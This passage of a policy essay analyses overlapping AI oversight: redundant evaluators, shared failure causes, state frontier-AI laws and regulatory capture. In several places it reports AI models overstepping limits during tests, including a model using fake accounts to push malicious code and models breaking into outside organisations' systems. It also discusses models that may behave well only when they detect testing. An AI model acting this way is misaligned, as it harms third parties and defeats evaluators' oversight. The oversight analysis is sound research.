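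The small-group argument is therefore stronger for monitoring than for self-government. Developers have the expertise to notice when a rival is neglecting safety, and a commercial reason to report it. But a small group of developers can also agree on a level of risk that suits them and endangers everyone else, so outsiders should set the limit and act on the reports.

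## Overlapping safeguards and the failures they share

Any outsider who checks an AI developer will sometimes miss a danger. Several checkers together may miss fewer, but only if they don't all miss the same ones.

### Duplication as a safety factor

Redundancy means having more than one safeguard do the same job, so that one can catch what another misses. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) against government reformers, who have usually treated duplication as waste. The paper opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a problem with the rudder. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to redundancy.

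Landau thought government could become reliable in the same way. The US Constitution provides for two legislative chambers, a presidential veto, courts and state governments, all of which may deal with the same matter. Such duplication can make failure much rarer. If a car has two independent braking circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces that to one time in a thousand.

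Suppose three checkers examine every new AI model and each misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of dangerous models will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). A single agency with the same 10 percent miss rate would have to cut it a hundredfold to match them.

Governments rarely create overlaps for this purpose. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, notes that more than a dozen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and that Congress has created 82 programs to improve teacher quality. Doran attributes much of this to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, which start programs to protect and expand their own territory. The overlap between the FTC and state attorneys general over AI was also unplanned. It comes from consumer protection laws much older than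 the technology. Bodies that overlap by accident can still catch mistakes, but nobody has arranged for them to fail independently.

### When one cause defeats every check

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings at each joint of its booster rockets, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. Cold stiffens rubber, so the freezing weather before the launch in January 1986 impaired both rings. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and all seven astronauts died.

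Engineers allow for this with a simple formula. Let p be the share of dangers that each checker misses, b the fraction of those misses that have a shared cause, and n the number of checkers. The share of dangers that all of them miss is roughly

bp + ((1−b)p)^n

The first term covers the shared misses, which get past every checker no matter how many there are. The second covers the independent misses, whose probabilities multiply like those of Landau's brake failures. With three checkers, a miss rate of 10 percent each and a shared fraction of one-fifth, the combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2 percent. That is about one-fifth the miss rate of a single checker, but about twenty times that of three independent ones.

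Adding checkers would hardly help, because even ten together would still miss 2 percent of dangers. Halving either the shared fraction or each checker's own miss rate would cut the joint miss rate to about 1 percent. A single agency that missed only 2 percent would do as well as the whole group, which is the best statistical argument for putting talent and money into one lead actor.

One-fifth is an assumption, since nobody knows the true fraction for AI oversight. Even a small fraction matters, though. If one miss in a hundred had a shared cause, three checkers would jointly miss about 0.2 percent of dangers, twice as many as if they were fully independent.

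### Misses and false alarms

Someone who judges a release can make a miss, which lets a dangerous system through, or a false alarm, which stops a safe one, whereas Landau's brakes can fail in only one way that matters. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. If a launch needs every office's approval, each additional office makes an unsafe launch less likely and a needless delay more likely. If any one office can approve a launch, each additional office has the opposite effect.

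The table shows what happens when three checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10 percent of safe ones.

| Rule for stopping a release | Misses, if errors are independent | False alarms, if errors are independent | Misses, if a fifth of errors are shared | False alarms, if a fifth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 0.1% | 27% | 2% | 24% |
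| Two of the three must object | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| All three must object | 27% | 0.1% | 24% | 2% |

Under the one-objection rule, a safe model is released only if all three checkers pass it. If each checker independently passes 90 percent of safe models, all three pass 0.9³ = 73 percent of them, and the rule blocks the other 27 percent. Redundancy prevents misses only when one objection is enough, or nearly enough, to stop a release.

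Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm at stake. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and a fifth of errors are shared. One checker would let through 1 dangerous model and stop 99 safe ones. Three checkers, any of whom could block a model, would let through about 0.2 and stop about 238. The extra checkers are worth having if a dangerous release does more harm than about 175 needless stops. A chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice would not do that much harm, but a catastrophe easily would, especially as most needless stops would only delay a model until someone had looked at it again.

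On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the people who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

Like those engineers, most outside evaluators of AI can only advise. Suppose a developer misses 10 percent of dangers, and an evaluator independently catches 90 percent of those. If the evaluator had the power to block, only 1 percent of dangers would get through. If the evaluator can only advise and the developer acts on half of its warnings, 5.5 percent would get through.

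### How people react to having a backup

Unlike braking circuits, people may work less hard when a backup is added. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task, while each agency chooses its own policy or level of effort. Several agencies can be less effective than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

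In the example above, the checkers would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of having three. With a fifth of misses shared, each would have to miss about 37 percent of dangers, up from 10, before the group did worse than one careful checker. Slackness is more dangerous among checkers who already think alike, since a miss rate of 20 percent would be enough if half of their misses were shared.

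Ting also writes that redundancy can help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies'. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims, and it can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency. By this reasoning, the public most needs several AI regulators when it can't find one it trusts and can't easily dismiss a bad one.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, made a related argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), giving reasons why more guards might not make nuclear sites safer. Guards may be less watchful when others are on duty. The people who run a system may also take more risks because they feel protected. For example, when Thiokol's managers finally recommended launching Challenger, they noted that the second O-ring would seal if the first did not.

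An AI developer could likewise test its own models less thoroughly because outsiders will test them again. In the example with three checkers, the developer would have to submit about five times as many dangerous models to cancel the protection the checkers give. This reliance on checkers would be hard to detect, because the developer would look much like one that was in a hurry.

Sagan also pointed out that every additional guard is another person who might help a thief. Extra AI evaluators bring similar risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes two incidents in its *Update on Security at METR* (2026). In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held a developer's secrets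 would be a more attractive target.

Safety tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute gave the company's Claude Mythos 5 model. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

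### What AI overseers have in common

Many of the bodies that check frontier AI would probably miss some of the same dangers, because the science they rely on is immature. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. If it has, a regulator, an insurer and an auditor who consult those scores will all make the same mistake.

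A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could fool every tester. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk assessment. After the British incident, the company and the institute both examined transcripts of what the models had done. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations were improved training and the models' awareness of being tested. The disagreement supports having two analysts, because either one alone might have settled on a single explanation.

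There are also few evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers one team's assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, but a flaw in its method could affect conclusions about all four. Test builders are a similar weak point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' systems without authorization. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

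AI tools are another likely source of shared mistakes. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar ones. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the four known incidents again but nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude might be slow to recognize misconduct that other versions of Claude would also consider acceptable.

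Using a rival company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions rather than safety reviews, and its models are now old, but the finding suggests that the shared fraction could be well above one-fifth.

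Finally, most outside checkers depend on the developer for information. If that information is incomplete, a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake, even if both are honest. Outside scrutiny can still help, as the search for unauthorized access shows. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in another set of transcripts, which it came across only while gathering material for METR, before METR had examined anything.

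### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also provided the best-documented recent example of a second check on a developer's judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of July 15. It concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR gave its assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

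METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. It commented on the draft, and METR made small changes that didn't alter its conclusions. An earlier METR review, from March, drew on more material, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to over two dozen questions.

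METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

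This matters for redundancy inside a company as well as between institutions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the potential harm. If METR is right, one of these three layers provided most of the protection, and it will weaken as models become more capable.

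A safeguard can also exist without operating. The same report disclosed that the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who included those filters when counting the safeguards on these exchanges would have counted too many.

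METR had seen the examples withheld from readers of Anthropic's report, so its review told them something they could not have learned for themselves. But the review came out three months after the date it concerned, so it couldn't have kept a dangerous model from being used in the meantime. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument rather than doing a new investigation, and could easily have missed any danger that Anthropic had failed to notice.

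Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get more access, similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

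### What independence would cost

When an evaluator gets better access, it relies less on the developer's account, but the public can end up relying more on the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a safety review shouldn't help rivals build more dangerous models. But much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

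Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their reasoning. This would bring in people who would be harmed by a catastrophe and have less to gain from fast progress. A regulator could help by reading the redacted evidence, but would need staff who can understand it and computers secure enough to hold it.

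Social independence is harder to arrange. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has a small staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

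METR's criticism of the August report is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The ties could still lead its staff to share the developers' assumptions about which dangers to look for, and stricter rules on who pays evaluators would not change that. Recruiting evaluators from other professions might help, but Anthropic reasonably asks for expertise as well as independence, and few people know frontier models well without knowing the people who build them. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is talking to Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July. Because these evaluators have such varied backgrounds, they are less likely to all miss the same dangers.

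Separate methods cost money because evaluators have to develop their own tests and pay for the computing power to run them. Governments do not always think the variety is worth the price. Congress authorized two manufacturers to produce engines for the F-35 fighter so that a fault in one design would not have to ground every plane, but Doran notes that the House voted in 2011 to stop funding one of the engines.

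Evaluators could write down their own estimate of the risk before they read the developer's. METR already had Anthropic's argument when it began its October review, and readers of a long, careful document find it hard to think of dangers it leaves out. Making a separate estimate first would take more of the evaluators' time, and the developer would have to supply raw evidence as well as a finished report.

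Cotra argues that the industry will probably need shared technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI. Such standards would probably improve weak evaluators, but they would also make evaluators more alike. Suppose a standard test cut each evaluator's miss rate from 10 to 4 percent but raised the fraction of those misses common to all evaluators from a fifth to a half. Three evaluators together would still miss about 2 percent of dangers, the same as before the standard. A regulator could require the standard test and also pay each evaluator to try something different, though developers would then wait longer for a decision.

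## Learning from different laws when a failure may be permanent

Variety among laws could be useful for much the same reason as variety among evaluators. If several states regulate frontier AI differently, officials elsewhere can see which rules work and copy them. This is an old argument for federalism, and it assumes that everyone can try again after a failed experiment.

### States as laboratories

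In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, arguing that a single state can act as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." If licensing made ice scarce in Oklahoma, Texans could still buy ice and would know not to copy the law.

In *Learning from Difference* (2008), Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a more organized version, which they found in the European Union and called experimentalist governance. Central and local authorities agree on broad goals, and the local ones choose their own methods. They report their results, review one another's, and revise both goals and methods in response. Experimentalist governance thus requires the comparison that Brandeis left to anyone who was interested.

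The argument has four premises:

1. Jurisdictions try different rules.
2. Outsiders can see the results.
3. A failure harms only the place that tried the rule.
4. Other places copy what worked.

Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted that governments would experiment enough. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) argues that politicians who try an untested policy may lose office if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can copy a success at little risk. Each politician would therefore rather wait for someone else to try first.

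Opponents of state AI laws dispute the premise that failures stay local. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson on state experiments: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that farmers can build special pig pens to satisfy California, but training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. One state's rules on training would therefore change the model that everyone uses.

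These critics worry about rules that are too strict, but their reasoning applies equally to rules that are too weak. If one state lets a developer release a dangerous model, that model can harm people in every other state and abroad.

### What waiting is worth

Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone who preserves a natural area this year can still develop it next year, but development may be permanent. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

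Suppose a new AI model would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is not. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Waiting a year costs 2 in delayed benefits, so a safe model then brings only 8. But suppose a year of testing reveals whether the model is dangerous, and the developer never releases a dangerous one. Waiting is then worth

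0.95 × 8 = 7.6

Immediate release would be better than waiting if the tests had less than a 38 percent chance of exposing a dangerous model. Even with perfect tests, it would be better if the chance that the model is dangerous were below about 2 percent.

Suppose ten governments face this choice, and one of them allows the model at once. If any harm stays inside that country, as Brandeis assumed of state experiments, the other nine can watch what happens and still expect 7.6 without running tests themselves.

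If a dangerous model would cost every country 100 wherever its developer released it, the other nine can expect much less from waiting:

0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6

The other nine governments still lose out by delaying, but the delay no longer protects them because the permissive government has already exposed everyone to the risk. They would now do better to allow the model immediately, which is worth 4.5 to them as long as further releases don't make a disaster worse.

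A government that accepted these numbers would not go first, because it would also prefer 7.6 to 4.5. But a government that put the chance of danger at 1 percent, perhaps wrongly, would go first.

### Three state laws

No US state has tried requiring proof of safety before release. The three states with frontier AI laws require developers to disclose how they manage the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, called this approach "trust but verify". Companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and officials check what they say.

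The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois.

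| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same as California | Very similar |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same as California | Very similar |
| Published safety framework | Yes, from large developers | Yes, from large developers | Yes, from large developers |
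| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

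A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. California and New York law define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes human control, or commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine.

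New York could have tested a bolder law, since its legislature first passed a bill that would have barred some releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor then negotiated a replacement that copies whole passages from California's law but shortens the reporting deadline, triples the fine for repeat violations, and requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". It also gives a new state office the power to write further rules.

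Large developers must register with New York and share the cost of running the office. Taxpayers no longer pay for the experiment, which partly answers Rose-Ackerman, but politicians still take the blame if it fails. The penalty for not registering is only $1,000 a day, on top of the unpaid share.

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that Illinois adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the state's fines match New York's. The law's main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether each company follows its own framework. A developer that promises little could therefore pass easily.

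The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue even for a developer with revenue of $500 million. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3 percent. California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents but set no fine for failing to do so. These developers would include a start-up that had spent billions of dollars of investors' money on training but had little revenue.

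The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to make disclosure flexible, but a less persuasive one for leaving officials without the power to stop a release, since they could use that power without writing detailed technical rules.

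### Copying before the results

So far, New York and Illinois have copied California's SB 53 without waiting for its results. New York's replacement text was before its legislature by January 6, 2026, five days after SB 53 took effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its law in July. California does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, so neither state could have used it to judge whether the law was working. The text they copied had already passed one legislature and been signed by one governor, but that is not evidence that it protects anyone.

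By December 2026, California's law was the only one of the three in force. New York opened its registration website on November 10 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

Results may also be hard to see once they exist. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous, combined figures once a year. Secrecy has a purpose, since a report could describe a weakness that attackers might exploit. The New York Legislature's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows the state's office to share reports with other governmental bodies. California's statute names the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients but does not clearly include other states. Neither law requires the states to compare what they learn, which is the central duty in Sabel and Zeitlin's scheme.

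Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. But if California's first summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether developers had none, failed to notice them, or didn't report them.

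The definition of a critical incident makes an empty report more likely. In California and New York, a theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or a full catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

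LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. The laws may not require developers to report near misses like these. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 a year after its passage, likewise says that California needs to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

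Even with full reporting, the three laws make a poor experiment. Icemakers in Oklahoma needed a license and those in other states did not, so an observer could compare them. But the same few AI developers do business in all three states. A company that has to report to New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait another 12 days before reporting to California. Once New York's deadline applies, nobody will be able to see how well California's 15-day deadline works on its own.

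### Colorado's correction

A state can reconsider an AI law after passing it, as Colorado did. In 2024 it passed a broad statute meant to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Legislators then spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

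On May 14, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act, which required broad governance programs and impact assessments. The new law gives people notice when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, an explanation if the outcome is bad, and rights to correct their data and have a human review the decision. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

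Legislators changed the original statute in response to objections and a lawsuit, and they may have been right to do so. But the statute never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so other states can't learn from it whether its rules, including impact assessments, would have reduced discrimination.

Colorado could also take its time revising its law. A person who loses a job offer because of a biased program is harmed, but the state can still improve the rules for later applicants. After a catastrophe, it could not make up for having corrected the law too late.

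### What is safe to test

Reporting deadlines, audits and disclosure rules are good subjects for experiments because a bad choice mostly wastes effort or leaves officials poorly informed, and legislators can fix it the following year. The main exception is the deadline for reporting emergencies. California and New York both require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and there is nothing to gain from testing a slower rule.

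States could learn more by varying their rules deliberately. Illinois, for example, could have some auditors read a developer's documents and others run their own tests, then compare the results. New York could record whether early reports led officials to do anything they could not have done 12 days later. Neither experiment would require anyone to release a more dangerous model.

Trial and error is a much worse way to find the threshold for catastrophe. If a regulator lets models become more capable until one causes a disaster, it learns where the limit was only after passing it. A model only slightly more capable than the last may still be able to do something entirely new.

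All three states use another kind of threshold, the amount of computing used in training, to decide which models to cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models. A definition that is too narrow could miss a dangerous model that a company trained more efficiently. From January 2027, California's technology department must review the definitions every year, considering new evidence, outside advice, and federal and international standards. Adjusting the definitions through yearly reviews is safer than waiting for an uncovered model to cause harm.

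Each developer sets the more important threshold, which is how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release without further protection. California and New York require large companies to explain how they set such thresholds, but do not set a minimum. The states have therefore left the riskiest experiment to the companies. If one developer sets its threshold too high, people who never used its products may be harmed.

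A government that wants to learn about dangerous capabilities should start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence accumulates. If the limit is too strict, society loses some benefits for a while, but if it is too lax, there may be no chance to tighten it. However, Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, and a company that profits from a strict rule may defend it. Colorado's experience is mildly reassuring because the state managed to relax a law that many people disliked.

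### Whether strict or lax rules spread

Strict rules can spread when a company would have to give up customers to escape them. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) called this the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, so they built cleaner cars, and other states later adopted its standards. If a company can escape a strict rule without giving anything up, lax rules can also spread. An American company can incorporate in Delaware and keep its offices, factories and customers where they are, so states have a reason to offer company law that managers like. Scholars still disagree about whether this competition between states has harmed shareholders.

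Selling access to a frontier model is more like selling cars. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common state standard wherever their customers are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have effectively created a national compliance standard. Both are predictions about laws that had barely begun to operate, but they are plausible because following one strict procedure is cheaper than following three different ones.

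The laws have become stricter about disclosure. The reporting deadline fell from 15 days to 72 hours, the maximum fine for a repeat violation rose from $1 million to $3 million, and Illinois added audits. But states have become more cautious about restricting the models. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as much broader than SB 53, and New York dropped its ban on some releases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law.

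This fits Rose-Ackerman's argument that politicians avoid risky experiments but does not prove it. Industry lobbying or sincere doubts about the stricter bills could have had the same effect, and three laws enacted within ten months are a small sample. The record does count against the fear Thierer raised before Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads* that states are importing European-style regulation. The EU can order a company to provide access to a model and can seek the model's withdrawal, but the California and New York laws give state officials neither power.

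Developers can move secret development and testing to another place more easily than they can move sales. New York's statute applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer could build an unreleased model elsewhere and keep it off computers in New York without losing customers there. For the accidents of 2026, which involved models still under test, the strictest state's rules may matter less than those of the most permissive place where a developer can run its experiments.

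## Whether many regulators are harder to capture than one

A developer that can't move its work to a more permissive place may try to make its regulator more permissive. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Several regulators are harder to capture than one, as supporters of polycentric governance often argue, but only under some decision rules.

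### What counts as capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company winning an argument in a public hearing. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly, counting industry influence only if it leads to policy that harms the public interest.

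Several other things look like capture from the outside. Suppose an AI agency drops a plan to make developers report accidents within a day. The developers may have argued openly that a day is too short to find out what happened, which is ordinary lobbying. The agency may have depended on the industry for information because it had nobody who could check this claim. Or its head may have disliked the rule before meeting any developer. It is clearly capture if officials thought the rule was needed but dropped it to gain future jobs, donations or the companies' goodwill. Capture can also be subtler, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that it need not involve corruption.

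The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring engineers helps an agency that depends on companies for information, but not one whose officials hope to work for those companies. Voters can replace politicians who sincerely agree with the industry. Adding regulators is mainly a remedy for capture, and it works only if companies can't win them all over in the same way.

Capture is also hard to prove. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule may match a group's wishes even if that group has not captured the regulator. The paper therefore studies an earlier stage, the evidence that people send to US agencies, using 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. The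 study found little support for the idea that companies can capture an agency through public comments alone, but it did not cover private meetings.

### How many regulators a firm must win over

Suppose a firm wants to release a model that its regulators ought to stop. It has a 30 percent chance of winning over each regulator, and its success with one doesn't affect its chances with the others.

| Decision rule | Whom the firm must win over | Chance of success |
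|---|---|---|
| A single regulator decides | That regulator | 30% |
| Any one of three can block | All three | 2.7% |
| A majority of three decides | Any two | 22% |
| The firm picks one of three, or any one can overrule the rest | Any one | 66% |

The 2.7 percent is 0.3³, the chance that all three regulators give in, and the 66 percent is 1 − 0.7³, the chance that at least one does. Adding two regulators can therefore cut the firm's chance of success to about an eleventh of what it was or more than double it. If one particular regulator can overrule the others, the firm's chance is 30 percent, the same as with a single regulator.

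American merger control is fairly close to a rule under which anyone can block a decision. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* notes that the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can each contest a merger. Penalties for AI developers work similarly, because a company that has won over one attorney general can still be sued by another. But few bodies can stop a release, and if an experiment needs no permission, the developer has nobody to win over.

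As with safety checks, the low figure holds only if the outcomes are independent. If a fifth of the firm's successes with each regulator had a shared cause, such as a friendly party winning an election, its chance of winning over all three would be about 8 percent instead of 2.7. That is still much better for the public than the 30 percent chance with a single regulator.

A rule that lets any one regulator block a release also helps people who want to stop a safe model for selfish reasons. They need only one regulator on their side, so the 66 percent chance applies to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that schools, healthcare, lawyers and media companies, whose interests AI threatens, will put pressure on a central regulator. The same groups could try each of several regulators in turn. As with honest false alarms, this drawback is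 worth accepting mainly for models that could do catastrophic harm.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give a different argument for multiple regulators. In their model, a firm has private information, and a regulator who discovers it may agree to hide it in return for a share of the firm's gains. To prevent this, the government has to offer the regulator a reward for honesty worth more than the firm's offer. Splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can leave each with less freedom to make such deals, so the government can pay less to keep them honest. This result depends on how the deals are made. Splitting helps when the regulators propose the deals and the firm accepts them regardless of its characteristics.

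This protection comes from dividing information among regulators and doesn't require any of them to have a veto. One body might inspect a developer's computer security, for example, while another tests its models. An inspector who agreed to hide a weakness would not know what the testers had found. The division would help less if the two bodies negotiated with the developer together.

### Bank examiners who took turns

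American banking provides a natural experiment in shared regulation. After a 1994 law, federal and state examiners began taking turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timetable did not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group systematically got the weaker banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare how federal and state examiners rated the same banks under the same rules.

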